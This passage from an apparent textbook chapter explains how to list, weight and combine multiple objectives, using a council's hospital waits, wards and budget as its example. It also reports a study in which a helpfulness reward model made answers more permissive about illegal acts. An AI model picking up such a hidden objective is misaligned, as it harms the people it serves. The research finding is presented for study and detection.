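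Keeney, who had written one of the six original studies, looked at the two building-evacuation lists in March 2025 and called them "better than most individuals could create", but he would not have used either to evaluate options. The lists compare poorly with published work by specialists, but most people don't have a specialist to help them. In a comparison that Simon and Siebert cite, experienced teachers saw no significant difference in quality between ChatGPT's goals for pupils with special needs and those written by special-education experts. The poor ratings are for lists from a small model. Simon and Siebert found broadly the same weaknesses when they ran some of the same requests on larger models of the time, but newer models may do better.

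They advise people to write their own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't narrow their thinking, then merge it with the model's list and have a person remove the overlaps. In their worked example, on energy policy for a defence department, a human list of nine objectives and a model's list of twelve became nine after merging and six after editing.

### Thresholds and scales

Whoever writes the list must also decide whether each objective is binary or scalar. The four-hour target treats an average wait of 3 hours 59 minutes as a success and one of 4 hours 1 minute as a failure. In the council's formula, that two-minute difference is worth at least 40 points, and 60 if the wards stay open. Waits of 4 hours 1 minute and 11 hours count as equally bad. A planner who could not meet the target would have no reason to keep waits from growing, and one who had met it would have no reason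 to shorten them further. "No ward closes" has the same fault, since it treats closing one ward the same as closing six.

On the other hand, a binary objective is easy to discuss and check. A forecaster can say that the hospitals have a 70 per cent chance of meeting the target, and a year later everyone will know whether they did. For a scalar objective, she has to estimate how likely each length of wait is, and the council has to say how much each reduction is worth. Some objectives are also binary by nature, such as complying with a rule when any breach would lose a hospital its licence.

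Several thresholds can approximate a scale. Suppose the council valued waits on a scale, with 40 points for an average of two hours or less, 10 points fewer for each extra hour, and nothing for six hours or more. A single four-hour target worth 40 points could be off by up to 20, because a wait close to four hours is worth about 20 points but would score either 40 or 0. Four targets worth 10 points each, at 2½, 3½, 4½ and 5½ hours, would reduce the largest error to 5 points. Waits of 3 hours 59 minutes and 4 hours 1 minute would both meet the 4½-hour and 5½-hour targets and score 20.

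There would still be a jump at each target, but of 10 points instead of 40. Doubling the number of targets would halve the error again, but there would be more targets to state and predict. The predictions would also have to be consistent. An average wait under 2½ hours is also under 3½, so the first target can't be more likely to be met than the second. If the value of a shorter wait changed faster over some ranges of waiting time than others, the council could put more targets in those ranges. For instance, if most of the harm came between the third and fourth hours, two targets in that hour would be more useful than two spread across the rest of the day.

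### Recovering objectives from a trained model

It is also possible to start from a score that people or a reward model have already given, and look for the objectives behind it. Obj-Disco, the method from Chen and colleagues that rebuilds a list from copies of a language model saved during training, treats this as a problem of approximation. Each candidate objective gives every answer a score between 0 and 1. A simple formula, such as a weighted sum, combines these scores to predict the reward:

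reward ≈ C(r₁, r₂, …, rₖ)

Here r₁ to rₖ are the scores on the k objectives and C is the formula. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the two sides, over answers from all the saved copies. At each step, the method adds the objective that reduces this error most.

The hospital table shows how such a search works. Suppose someone knows the eight utilities but not where they come from, and has so far found only one objective, short waits. The best prediction is then 70 for the four outcomes with short waits and 20 for the other four, and the error is about 21. The prediction is furthest off for two outcomes. It is 30 too high when short waits are the only objective met, and 30 too low when all three are met. These outcomes differ in whether wards close and whether the hospitals meet their budget, so open wards and meeting the budget are both natural candidates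 for the next objective. Adding open wards cuts the error to about 7, while adding the budget leaves it at almost 21, so the search adds open wards next.

Obj-Disco uses a second language model to propose candidate objectives from the text of the first model's answers, because those answers don't come with a table of features. The second model reads answers to the prompts with the highest average error in a random pool. It also receives the objectives already on the list, to discourage repeats.

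The best candidate must then pass the two checks on its wording and its trend. In the first, other language models score answers using only the written description. This is a numerical version of the test for vague wording, because a description that different judges apply differently is likely to fail. In the second, the average score during training must follow a simple curve, such as a straight line or a rise that levels off. If a candidate fails either check, the method drops it and continues the search.

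Chen and colleagues used a demanding test to get the recovery figure of more than 90 per cent. They trained a new model on the recovered list, scored its answers with the original reward, and divided that score by the score of the model trained directly on the original reward. A much simpler method, which shows a language model a random sample of answers and asks it for a full list of objectives at once, came close in some tests, though its results varied more.

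The methods differed more in the case study on safety, where a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness also made answers more permissive about illegal acts. In one typical run, Obj-Disco gave permissiveness a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for specific, clear advice and 0.27 for length. It found a harmful objective of this kind in 58.8 per cent of 34 runs, while the simpler method never did. A fixed, handwritten list of fifteen objectives found one in 44.1 per cent of runs, which is within the margin of error of Obj-Disco's result. A good checklist may do nearly as well if its author anticipates the fault.

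People often failed to recognise the recovered objectives. Chen and colleagues showed participants examples of how answers had changed in training and asked which of four objectives the examples illustrated. Participants chose correctly 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In another study, participants saw an answer from the original model and picked the most similar of four other answers. They picked the one from the model trained on Obj-Disco's list 35.6 per cent of the time, more often than any other. The list reflects some of what the training rewarded, but people can't always tell from it how the model will behave.

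### What the objectives mean to different groups

Obj-Disco recovers one list of objectives from one reward. When many people compare options, their choices may reflect different priorities or different ideas of what an objective means. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two differences in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*.

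Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues start with a list of named values, so their method does not discover new ones. Each person compares pairs of behaviours several times, saying which is better overall and which is better by each value. The method uses the answers about single values to learn one scoring function per value, which everyone shares. It uses the overall answers to sort people into groups and learn a set of weights for each group, and it also learns a way of acting that suits each group. The researchers prefer comparisons to records of what people do, because a system that learns only from good behaviour may be unable to tell a mediocre option from a terrible one.

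They judge the result partly by how often two rankings disagree. A group's weights should reproduce its members' comparisons, and two groups should differ enough to justify keeping both. For example, the two councillors who disagreed about money ranked eight outcomes, which make 28 pairs. They put four pairs in opposite orders, and on three more only one of them is indifferent. They agree on the remaining 21. If the planner treated them as one group with one set of weights, it would be wrong about at least one councillor's preference on seven pairs, a quarter of the total.

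The approach assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and disagree mainly about its importance. That is plausible for "no ward closes" and much less so for "fairness". If one councillor thinks a fair hospital treats the sickest first and another thinks it treats people in order of arrival, an average of their judgements may describe neither view. Listing the two as separate objectives would be better. The method also combines values by a weighted sum, so it could reproduce the 20 points for having short waits and open wards together only if someone listed that combination as a separate value.

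### When to stop adding

Much of this evidence suggests that first lists are too short, but the language models' lists of twenty were worse than the experts' shorter ones. Every extra objective adds questions that someone must answer, especially if it might interact with others.

Extra objectives can also lead to double counting. Suppose the council kept "hire more emergency doctors" on the list and gave it 15 points. A plan that shortened waits by hiring doctors would score 55 for a benefit worth 40, and one that hired doctors without shortening waits would score 15 for no benefit. Simon and Siebert also warn of splitting bias, in which people give a concern more total weight because the list divides it into several items. Three objectives about waiting and one about money can bias an evaluation towards shorter waits before anyone has discussed priorities.

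Agreement also becomes harder as the list grows, because everyone who uses it has to read each objective the same way. If the chance of that is 95 per cent for each objective, independently of the others, the chance that everyone reads the whole list the same way is 77 per cent for five objectives and 36 per cent for twenty.

Under Keeney's criteria, an objective belongs on the list only if the choice can affect it and it is needed to identify the best option. The council may care about the city's air, but if every hospital plan leaves the air equally clean, air quality cannot change the decision. Before dropping an objective, the council can ask whether removing it would reverse the ranking of any two realistic plans. The answer depends on the plans, so a new one, such as a plan that moves a hospital next to a motorway, is a reason to ask again.

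A means objective removed from the list can still be useful because, as Bond and colleagues point out, means objectives help people think of new options. The council can remove "hire more emergency doctors" from the evaluation and give it to the planner as something to try.

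## Choosing a combination rule and setting the weights

Once the council has agreed on its three objectives, it must decide how to combine them. The additive rule is the simplest choice, but its accuracy depends on how the council feels about gambles.

### When adding is exact

Suppose the council can choose between two gambles, each of which depends on a coin toss. The hospitals miss their budget in every case.

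| Gamble | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Short waits and open wards (90) | Neither (0) | 45 |
| Second | Short waits only (40) | Open wards only (30) | 35 |

Both gambles give a 50 per cent chance of short waits and a 50 per cent chance of open wards. Under an additive rule, each objective contributes its weight multiplied by its probability, whatever happens to the others, so the two gambles must be equally good. The council prefers the first by 10 points, so no additive rule can represent its preferences exactly.

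The converse also holds. If someone is indifferent between the two gambles, the value of meeting both objectives plus the value of meeting neither must equal the sum of the values of meeting each one alone. Since meeting neither is worth 0, meeting both is worth the sum of the separate values. Peter Fishburn, and later Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa in their 1976 textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, set out the general condition, called additive independence. It means that a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each objective the same marginal probability, which is its overall chance of being met. An additive rule is exact if and only if this condition holds.

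The gap between two gambles like these is always half the interaction, so for the council, whose interaction is 20, the gap is 10. The sign reverses when objectives partly replace each other. The tenant values a garden at 6, a park across the road at 5 and both together at 7. A coin toss between the garden and the park is therefore worth 5.5, and the tenant prefers it to a coin toss between both and neither, which is worth 3.5.

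The council's other two pairs pass the test. A coin toss between getting both short waits and a balanced budget and getting neither is worth 25, and so is a toss between getting only one and getting only the other. For open wards and the budget, both gambles are worth 20. In all these tests, the hospitals fail the third objective, so the council should repeat them with that objective met, in case all three interact. With twenty objectives, there are 190 pairs, and for each pair there are 262,144 combinations in which the other eighteen objectives can be met or failed. Nobody can run all those tests, so an analyst would test the pairs that seem likely to interact.

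Failing the test matters only when outcomes are uncertain. If the council ignores the interaction and just adds 40, 30 and 10, all eight outcomes are still ranked correctly, including the tie between short waits alone and open wards with a balanced budget. A planner who knew what every plan would achieve could safely use the sum. But suppose the planner must choose between the first gamble and a guarantee of short waits alone. The council values the gamble at 45 and the guarantee at 40, so it prefers the gamble. Under an additive rule, the gamble is worth the average of the weights on short waits and open wards, which is always less than the larger weight. Any additive rule that gives short waits more weight than open wards will therefore rank the guarantee above the gamble.

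Additive rules are still the most common in practice, mainly because their weights are easy to find. If the interactions between objectives are small, the error from ignoring them may be too small to justify a more complicated rule.

### Rules with interactions

The multiplicative rule allows interactions without asking many more questions. With utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, it is

1 + ku = (1 + kw₁x₁)(1 + kw₂x₂)…(1 + kwₙxₙ)

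Here each x is 1 if the outcome meets that objective and 0 if it does not, and each w is the utility of meeting that objective alone. Meeting an objective adds more utility when the outcome also meets others if k is positive, and less if k is negative. As k approaches zero, the rule becomes a sum. People don't have to be asked about k, because it can be calculated from the weights once the utility of meeting all the objectives together is set to 1.

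For the council, weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 give a k of about 0.99. On the scale from 0 to 100, the rule scores short waits with open wards at 82 instead of 90. It also adds interactions that the council doesn't have, scoring short waits with a balanced budget at 54 instead of 50, and open wards with a balanced budget at 43 instead of 40. Because k has to account for every interaction, the rule spreads the 20 points across all the pairs.

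A test can reveal this problem in advance. If the wards close, the council thinks a balanced budget is as good as a one-in-four chance of short waits. If the wards stay open, short waits are worth more, so a balanced budget is only as good as a one-in-six chance of them. The multiplicative rule requires these two chances to be equal. It suits objectives that all reinforce each other, or all replace each other, in a similar way.

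Another approach is to put the objectives that interact into small groups and add up the values of the groups. The council needs only two groups:

u = u₁(a, b) + u₂(c)

The first group is worth 90 for short waits and open wards, 40 for short waits alone, 30 for open wards alone and 0 for neither. The second is worth 10 if the hospitals meet their budget and 0 if they don't. These values reproduce the whole table.

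The condition for this kind of rule is generalised additive independence. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, trace the idea to Fishburn and the name to Bacchus and Grove. The condition holds when a person is indifferent between any two gambles that give the same probability to every combination of results within each group. For example, the council could toss a coin that gives it all three objectives on heads and none on tails, or one that gives it short waits and open wards on heads and a balanced budget on tails. In both gambles, short waits and open wards come together half the time, and the hospitals meet their budget half the time. Both gambles are worth 50, so the grouping passes.

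Grouping objectives saves a lot of work when the list is long. Twenty objectives in ten separate pairs need 31 numbers, including the starting value, only ten more than an additive rule needs.

Groups may overlap. Suppose the council adds a fourth objective, D, that every ward has enough nurses. D is worth 20 alone, and D and open wards are worth 60 together, but D doesn't interact with waits or the budget. The groups are now {A, B}, {B, D} and {C}. To value short waits, open wards and enough nurses together, the council adds 90 for the first group and 60 for the second, then subtracts 30 because both groups include open wards, for a total of 120.

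Overlaps make the separate values harder to interpret. In this example, moving 60 points from the first group to the second whenever the wards stay open would leave every total the same. But the first group would then give 40 points to short waits alone and 30 to short waits with open wards, as if keeping wards open made things worse. Braziunas and Boutilier point out that the same utility function can be split in infinitely many ways, so a group's values mean nothing until the person asking about them fixes a reference point.

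They solve this by specifying what happens to objectives that share a group with the ones being compared. When an analyst asks the council to compare combinations of short waits and open wards, she tells it to assume a fixed result for nurses, because nurses share a group with wards. She doesn't have to mention the budget. She then asks a few questions about complete outcomes to put all the groups on the same scale.

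Someone has to identify the groups before this method can be used. Braziunas and Boutilier take the groups as given and leave finding them to later work. If the groups are wrong, the method can miss an interaction, as an additive rule does.

### Priorities and hard constraints

All these rules let a large enough gain on one objective make up for a loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) objects to this when the loss is severe, as do Zhou and colleagues. It recommends keeping the scores separate and using strict priorities or hard constraints where no trade-off is acceptable.

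Their pilot study tested four language models on 91 prompts about difficult cases, including conflicts between values, disagreements between groups and requests with missing information. The models recognised the difficulty and dealt with it properly in only 13.7 per cent of the 364 answers. The study did not compare combination rules, so it can't show that a constraint would have produced better answers than a weighted sum.

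A hard constraint excludes every option that breaks it. Suppose the hospitals' budget is a hard constraint and only two plans are available. The first overspends but achieves short waits and keeps wards open, and the council values it at 90. The second keeps wards open within the budget, and the council values it at 40. The constraint selects the second plan. That is right if the law leaves the council no choice. If meeting the budget is only something the council cares about, choosing the second plan loses 50 points of value to meet an objective worth 10.

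Constraints are easy to state and check, and the council needs no weight for a constrained objective. But few plans can guarantee an outcome, so the council has to set a minimum probability, such as a 95 per cent chance of meeting the budget. It must then reject a plan with a 94.9 per cent chance, however good the plan is otherwise, and a 99 per cent chance counts no more than a 95 per cent chance.

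A strict priority has a different drawback. A system may give up any amount of a lesser objective for a tiny improvement in the most important one, as in the earlier case of the AI system and its shutdown instruction. A threshold prevents this because the system first brings the most important objective up to an acceptable level and then improves the others. The result depends heavily on the threshold.

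### Favouring the worst-served objective

Another way to stop one objective from making up for another is to judge each option by its lowest score. Under this rule, called maximin, an option that scores 3 on both of two objectives beats one that scores 2.9 and 100. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, tested several softer versions. They use a curve to adjust each objective's score before adding, so that losses count for more than gains. The most successful version, SFELLA, replaces a score x with

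- ln(x + 1) if x is above zero
- 1 − e⁻ˣ if x is zero or below.

A loss of 1 on one objective becomes about −1.7, which takes a gain of about 4.6 on another to offset. A loss of 2 becomes about −6.4, which takes a gain of nearly 600 to offset.

Smith and colleagues tested the rules on simple simulated agents that learn by trial and error, each with a task to complete and a safety objective. In one environment, an agent delivers bottles and may drop and break one if it carries two at once. In a second version, it can pick up dropped bottles. In the Doors environment, the agent can take a shortcut but should close the doors behind it. In Sokoban, it must move a box without pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck. The table gives the average scores over 5,000 training episodes, with 100 runs for each rule. Under the threshold rule, from earlier work by Peter Vamplew and colleagues,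 the task counts only once safety reaches a set level.

| Environment | SFELLA | Threshold rule | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 |

SFELLA did better than the threshold rule in three environments and much worse in the fourth. Its advantage was mostly that it learned faster and made fewer mistakes during training. After training, the best of the new rules performed about as well as the threshold rule.

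The results also depended on the units. When Smith and colleagues multiplied the safety scores in Sokoban by ten, SFELLA's result rose from −10.29 to 10.92. When they multiplied the safety scores for breakable bottles by a hundred, SFELLA's result fell from 6.54 to −3.49, well below the plain sum's 6.05. A curve that treats a loss of 2 so differently from a loss of 1 will give different answers if someone measures waits in minutes instead of hours. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call setting relative scales unavoidable and list it among the main unsolved problems.

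SFELLA's performance also depends on when it applies the curve. In the tests above, it applied the curve to the agent's estimate of its total future score on each objective. When the researchers instead applied the curve to each reward as the agent received it, SFELLA no longer beat the threshold rule in the breakable bottles test.

*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2023), a later article by the same three researchers, compares SFELLA with an older rule that gives almost no credit for large gains. In a foraging task with a new resource that the agent's work did not deplete, Smith and colleagues found that SFELLA collected more of it while giving up very little of the old resource, which shows that a rule can guard against losses without ignoring gains.

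With many objectives, almost any action makes at least one of them worse, so a cautious rule may rate doing nothing above every alternative. Smith and colleagues suggest having the system ask a person for help if the cautious rule rejects an action that a plain sum would choose and no other plan is usable.

SFELLA would not help the council represent its table of utilities. The council's objectives are binary, so a curve would only replace each objective's two values with two others, which is the same as changing its weight. The results would still be added without an interaction term, so the council would still be missing its 20 points.

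### What linear weights cannot select

Rules of this kind are useful when balance itself has value, because a weighted sum can't always select a balanced option. Suppose three options score as follows on two objectives.

| Option | First objective | Second objective |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Neither X nor Y is at least as good as Z on both objectives, so someone could reasonably choose Z. But no weights select it. Z scores 0.45 on both objectives, so if the weights add up to 1, its total is always 0.45, while whichever of X and Y does better on the more heavily weighted objective gets at least 0.5. On a graph of the available options, weights can select only those on the outer edge, and Z lies inside that edge, below the straight line between X and Y. If Z scored 0.55 on both objectives, equal weights would select it. Bao and colleagues count this inability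 to select options like Z among the structural limits of single scores.

Whether this is a real loss depends on what the scores mean. If they are probabilities of meeting two objectives that don't interact, a coin toss between X and Y gives each objective a 50 per cent chance. That is better than Z on both, so someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to want Z.

Z could still be the council's best option, because short waits and open wards are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If Z had a 45 per cent chance of achieving both and otherwise achieved neither, its expected utility would be 40.5, just above the 40 for guaranteed short waits. But a rule that includes the 20 points for this interaction would correctly select Z.

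The limit is more serious when the scores measure how well each objective does in the actual outcome. Suppose each score is the share of the care it needs that one of two districts receives. X and Y each give one district all the care it needs and the other none, and tossing a coin between them still leaves one district with none. Residents might reasonably prefer Z, which gives both districts 45 per cent. Maximin selects Z because its lowest score is 0.45, against 0 for X and Y. SFELLA also selects Z, with a total of about 0.74 against 0.69. A council that values balance could also keep using weights and add an objective such as "no district receives less than 40 per cent of the care it needs".

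### Asking for the numbers

Once the council has a rule, someone has to find the numbers to use in it. One method is the standard gamble, which put Bangkok at 0.75 in the holiday example. An analyst might ask whether the council prefers short waits and open wards for certain, or a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of meeting all three objectives and a 20 per cent chance of meeting none. The council prefers the certain outcome, but switches to the gamble when the chance of meeting all three rises to 95 per cent. At 90 per cent it is indifferent, so the certain outcome has a utility of 90.

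An exact point of indifference is difficult to state, so the analyst can instead ask yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the remaining range. Five answers narrow a range of 100 points to about 3.

People tend to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are. If councillors treat a 90 per cent chance as 80 per cent, they will demand better odds before accepting the gamble, and the method will overestimate the utility of the certain outcome. The analyst can check for this by measuring the same outcome with a different gamble. If short waits are worth 40, and short waits with open wards are worth 90, the council should be indifferent between having short waits with open wards and taking a gamble that has a five-in-six chance of meeting all three objectives and otherwise delivers only short waits. If the council's answer is far from five in six, at least one of the numbers is wrong.

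The analyst can set swing weights without asking about probabilities. She asks the council to imagine an outcome with long waits, closed wards and an overspent budget, and to choose the one problem it would most like to fix. The council chooses the long waits, so shortening them gets 100 points. She then asks how much the other improvements are worth by comparison, and the council gives 75 points to keeping the wards open and 25 to balancing the budget. These points are in the same proportion as 40, 30 and 10.

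For an additive rule, the analyst rescales the points to add up to 100, which gives weights of 50, 37.5 and 12.5. These weights leave out the interaction, so short waits alone get a value of 50 instead of 40. To include the interaction, she also has to ask the council about fixing waits and wards together. The council gives that 225 points, and adding 25 for the budget makes 250. Dividing all the points by 2.5 recovers the values in the table.

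Comparing losses from the best outcome with gains from the worst is a useful check of whether an additive rule fits. If the hospitals meet all three objectives, the council loses 60 points if waits become long, 50 if wards close and 10 if the hospitals overspend. If the hospitals meet none, the council gains 40, 30 and 10 points for fixing each of these problems alone. The losses and gains would match under an additive rule, so the 20-point differences for waits and wards show that these two objectives interact.

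The analyst can also ask trade-off questions, especially for scalar objectives. Suppose the council values waits on the scale described earlier, where each hour between two and six is worth 10 points. The analyst asks how much longer the council would let patients wait in return for a balanced budget. An answer of one hour means balancing the budget is worth 10 points. Because waits may interact with wards, she has to say what happens to the wards in both cases.

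### Asking only what the decision needs

The council rarely needs exact numbers to make a decision. Craig Boutilier points out in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* that the utility of an impossible outcome doesn't affect the decision, and that other information may not improve the choice enough to be worth obtaining. For example, if one plan achieves short waits and open wards and another achieves only a balanced budget, the council can choose without stating any weights.

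*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a method for recommending a decision based on a person's answers to a series of questions. The method starts with a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have, updates it after each answer, and stops when the expected loss from following its recommendation falls below a level set in advance.

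*Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, uses maximum regret instead of these probabilities. An option's maximum regret is the most utility that someone could lose by choosing it instead of the best option, given their answers so far. The method recommends the option with the smallest maximum regret and asks questions that might reduce that regret further.

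Suppose one plan guarantees only short waits and another guarantees only open wards. The council's answers so far show only that short waits are worth between 30 and 60 points, and open wards between 20 and 50. Choosing short waits could leave the council up to 20 points worse off than choosing open wards, while choosing open wards could leave it up to 40 points worse off, so the planner recommends short waits.

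The planner then asks whether the council would rather have open wards for certain or a gamble with a 35 per cent chance of meeting all three objectives and otherwise meeting none. The council prefers the gamble, so open wards are worth at most 35 points, and choosing short waits can now leave the council at most 5 points worse off. Offered short waits for certain or the same gamble, the council chooses short waits, so they are worth at least 35. The planner can stop because short waits are at least as good as open wards, even though it still doesn't know whether short waits are worth 35 points or 60.

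In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier combine this method with groups of objectives. They tested it on a car-rental problem with 26 features and about 61 billion possible combinations. Using thirteen groups of at most five features each, they could represent preferences over all these combinations with 378 numbers. Most versions of the method cut the maximum regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than forty questions, and choosing the next question took about a second.

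Questions about a few features at a time removed most of the regret. The simplest kind, a choice between two partial descriptions, was very effective for about the first ten questions. Only methods that also included questions about complete cars eliminated regret. These results are averages over twenty simulated customers, who always answered consistently. Real people get tired, contradict themselves and are influenced by a question's wording, and Braziunas and Boutilier left experiments with real people for later work.

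A language model can conduct such an interview in ordinary language. Li, Tamkin, Goodman and Andreas tried this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), on tasks that included recommending articles and making moral judgements. They found that people's answers to the model's questions often predicted their preferences better than instructions they wrote themselves. But such an interview won't necessarily produce weights. If the council wants numbers it can check and dispute, the model still has to ask about specific gambles or trade-offs and record the answers.

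### Two biases in weights

People often decide how important an objective is without considering how much it could change. The question "How important are waiting times?" has no exact answer until someone gives a range of waiting times. On the council's scale, reducing the average wait from six hours to two is worth 40 points, and reducing it from four hours to three is worth 10. A councillor who thinks that waits "count for 40" might give 40 points to the smaller improvement and rank it above keeping the wards open, which is worth 30.

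Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993 that people adjusted their weights too little when the range of an objective changed. To check for this bias, the analyst can ask for the same weight twice, some time apart, with the second range half as wide. If each unit of the objective is equally valuable, the weight should also halve. If it hardly changes, she should ask again with swing weights and state both ends of the range in the question. She should be just as specific about binary objectives, because "the hospitals miss their budget" could mean they overspend by a few pounds or by fifty million.

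The other bias is splitting bias, which Simon and Siebert warned of. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt showed it in experiments in 1988. It may arise because people start by giving every item about the same weight and then adjust too little.

Asking for an objective's weight both as a whole and in parts can show whether splitting it changes the total. Suppose a councillor gives 40 points to shorter waits for everyone. On another day, with separate items for adults and children, she gives 25 points to each. The total has risen to 50, although the patients and the improvement are the same. If her preferences are additive, at least one set of answers is wrong, and she can settle on a total and then divide it between the two groups.

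The difference might also come from an interaction between the two improvements. Shortening waits for one group may be worth 25 points to her on its own because it would relieve most of the pressure on staff, so doing the same for the other group would add only 15. The coin-toss test can help distinguish these explanations. If she is indifferent between a toss that gives her both improvements or neither and a toss that gives her one or the other, the extra 10 points probably come from how the list divides her concern. If she prefers the toss that gives her one or the other, the improvements partly replace each other, and the rule needs a negative interaction between them.

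## Measuring the error of the approximation

Suppose the council's list is complete and every number in its table is right. If the planner still uses an additive rule, the only error comes from the interaction that the rule leaves out. Anyone with the table can calculate the size of that error and how much worse it could make the planner's decision.

### The best additive rule for the hospitals

The approximation error of a rule is the largest gap, over all outcomes, between the true utility and the value that the rule assigns. In the council's formula, 40a + 30b + 10c + 20ab, only the last term is not additive, and an additive rule can copy part of it. Short waits add 40 points if wards close and 60 if they stay open, which averages 50. Open wards add 30 or 50, which averages 40. Using these averages as weights amounts to splitting the interaction into an additive part and a remainder:

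20ab = (10a + 10b − 5) + r

The remainder r is 5 if the outcome meets both A and B or neither, and −5 if it meets only one of them. With both, 20 = 15 + 5. With one, 0 = 5 − 5, and with neither, 0 = −5 + 5. Adding the part in brackets to the rest of the formula gives the fitted rule:

−5 + 50a + 40b + 10c

| Objectives that the outcome meets | True utility | Fitted value | True minus fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
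| None | 0 | −5 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 30 | 35 | −5 |
| A | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| B and C | 40 | 45 | −5 |
| A and C | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| A and B | 90 | 85 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 100 | 95 | 5 |

The rule is off by exactly 5 points on every outcome, and no additive rule has a smaller maximum error. As the coin-toss test showed, an additive rule must give "A and B" plus "none" the same total as "A" plus "B", but the actual totals are 90 and 70. The errors on these four outcomes must account for the 20-point difference, so at least one of them must be 5 points or more.

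Other weights the council might have used do worse. If the council keeps 40, 30 and 10 but drops the interaction, the rule is exact for six outcomes and 20 points too low for the two that combine short waits with open wards. The swing weights of 50, 37.5 and 12.5, which the analyst got by rescaling the council's points, are off by up to 12.5 points.

The constant of −5 centres the errors around zero. Without it, they would run from 0 to 10. The constant also gives the worst outcome a negative value, but the planner adds the same constant to every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses.

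### What the error can cost

Like the plain sum of 40, 30 and 10, the fitted rule can mislead the planner only when a plan's results are uncertain. An expected value is an average over outcomes, so a rule that is within Δ of the true utility on every outcome is also within Δ on every plan. Write u for a plan's true expected utility and v for its expected value under the rule, and suppose the planner chooses plan Y over plan X:

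1. u(Y) ≥ v(Y) − Δ, because the rule overvalues Y by at most Δ.
2. v(Y) ≥ v(X), because the planner chose Y.
3. v(X) ≥ u(X) − Δ, because the rule undervalues X by at most Δ.

Together these give u(Y) ≥ u(X) − 2Δ. Choosing by the rule therefore loses at most 2Δ, which is 10 points for the council.

Two plans show how a loss arises. Plan X depends entirely on one reform, which either works or fails. Plan Y is certain to fix exactly one of the two problems, and it has an independent 50 per cent chance of meeting the budget.

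| Plan | Possible results | True expected utility | Fitted expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | A and B, or nothing, at 50–50 | 45 | 40 |
| Y | A only or B only, at 50–50, with a 50 per cent chance of C | 40 | 45 |

The planner picks Y, and the council loses 5 points. If Y had only a 1 per cent chance of meeting the budget, its true value would be 35.1, but the rule would give 40.1. The planner would still pick Y, and the council would lose 9.9 points, almost the maximum.

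The planner can use the same bound to decide when to rely on the rule. If one plan leads another by more than 2Δ under the rule, it really is better. So the planner can act on any lead of more than 10 points and ask the council directly when the lead is smaller, as it was here.

The rule's errors for X and Y have opposite signs because X always meets both A and B or neither, while Y always meets exactly one. For any plan, the error in points is 5 × (P(both or neither) − P(exactly one)). If every plan has the same chance of meeting both or neither, the errors are identical and the rule ranks the plans correctly.

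### Whether the error grows with the list

With twenty objectives the table is too large to write out, and small interactions might add up to a large error. Suppose a city values each open clinic at 5 points, plus 1 point for having any clinic open at all, and it has twenty clinics. An analyst who asks about each clinic on its own is told 6 points every time, so she values twenty open clinics at 120 points. They are worth 101, so her rule is off by 19. The error comes from her choice of weights, because a rule with a constant of ½ and a weight of 5 for each clinic is never off by more than half a point.

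In 1983 the mathematicians Nigel Kalton and J. W. Roberts proved that good weights of this kind always exist if the preferences are nearly additive in a certain sense. Let f(S) be the utility of an outcome that meets exactly the objectives in the set S. For two sets S and T, the union S∪T contains every objective that is in either of them, and the intersection S∩T contains only those in both. A utility function is additive exactly when, for all S and T,

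f(S) + f(T) = f(S∪T) + f(S∩T)

Suppose the two sides differ by at most ε. The theorem then guarantees that some additive rule with a constant term is within Kε of f on every outcome. K does not depend on the number of objectives, so adding objectives does not increase this error bound as long as ε stays the same.

For the council, let S be short waits, and let T be open wards and a balanced budget. The left side is 40 + 40 = 80 and the right side is 100 + 0 = 100, a difference of 20. No other choice of S and T gives a bigger difference, so ε is 20.

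Nobody knows the exact value of K. Kalton and Roberts's proof put it at no more than 44.5, and Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, lowered the ceiling to 12.65. They also constructed a function of 70 items that shows K is at least 1. In some cases they found the exact answer, which is ½:

- There are four objectives. The constant can't be larger for three, since one can always add a fourth objective that is worth nothing.
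- The utility depends only on how many objectives the outcome meets.
- The objectives only ever replace one another, so that meeting one never adds more when the outcome already meets others. Reversing all the signs shows that the constant is also ½ when objectives only ever reinforce one another.

With K at ½, the council's best additive rule can be off by at most 10 points, and the actual error is 5. Feige and colleagues also show that ε is never more than four times the error of the best additive rule, which generalizes the argument about the four outcomes. So even without the table, the council could infer from an ε of 20 that its best additive rule is off by between 5 and 10 points.

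The hospital example illustrates the argument for reinforcing objectives. The rule with weights 50, 40 and 10 and no constant never undervalues an outcome, and it correctly gives 100 points for meeting all three objectives. It also gives a total of 100 points to short waits alone and the opposite outcome, open wards with a balanced budget. Their true utilities add up to 80, so the rule overvalues the pair by 20 points. In general, the total overvaluation of an outcome and its opposite can't exceed ε. Since neither is undervalued, neither can be overvalued by more than ε. Subtracting ε/2 from every value the rule gives therefore leaves an error of at most ε/2 in either direction.

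### Two versions of the theorem

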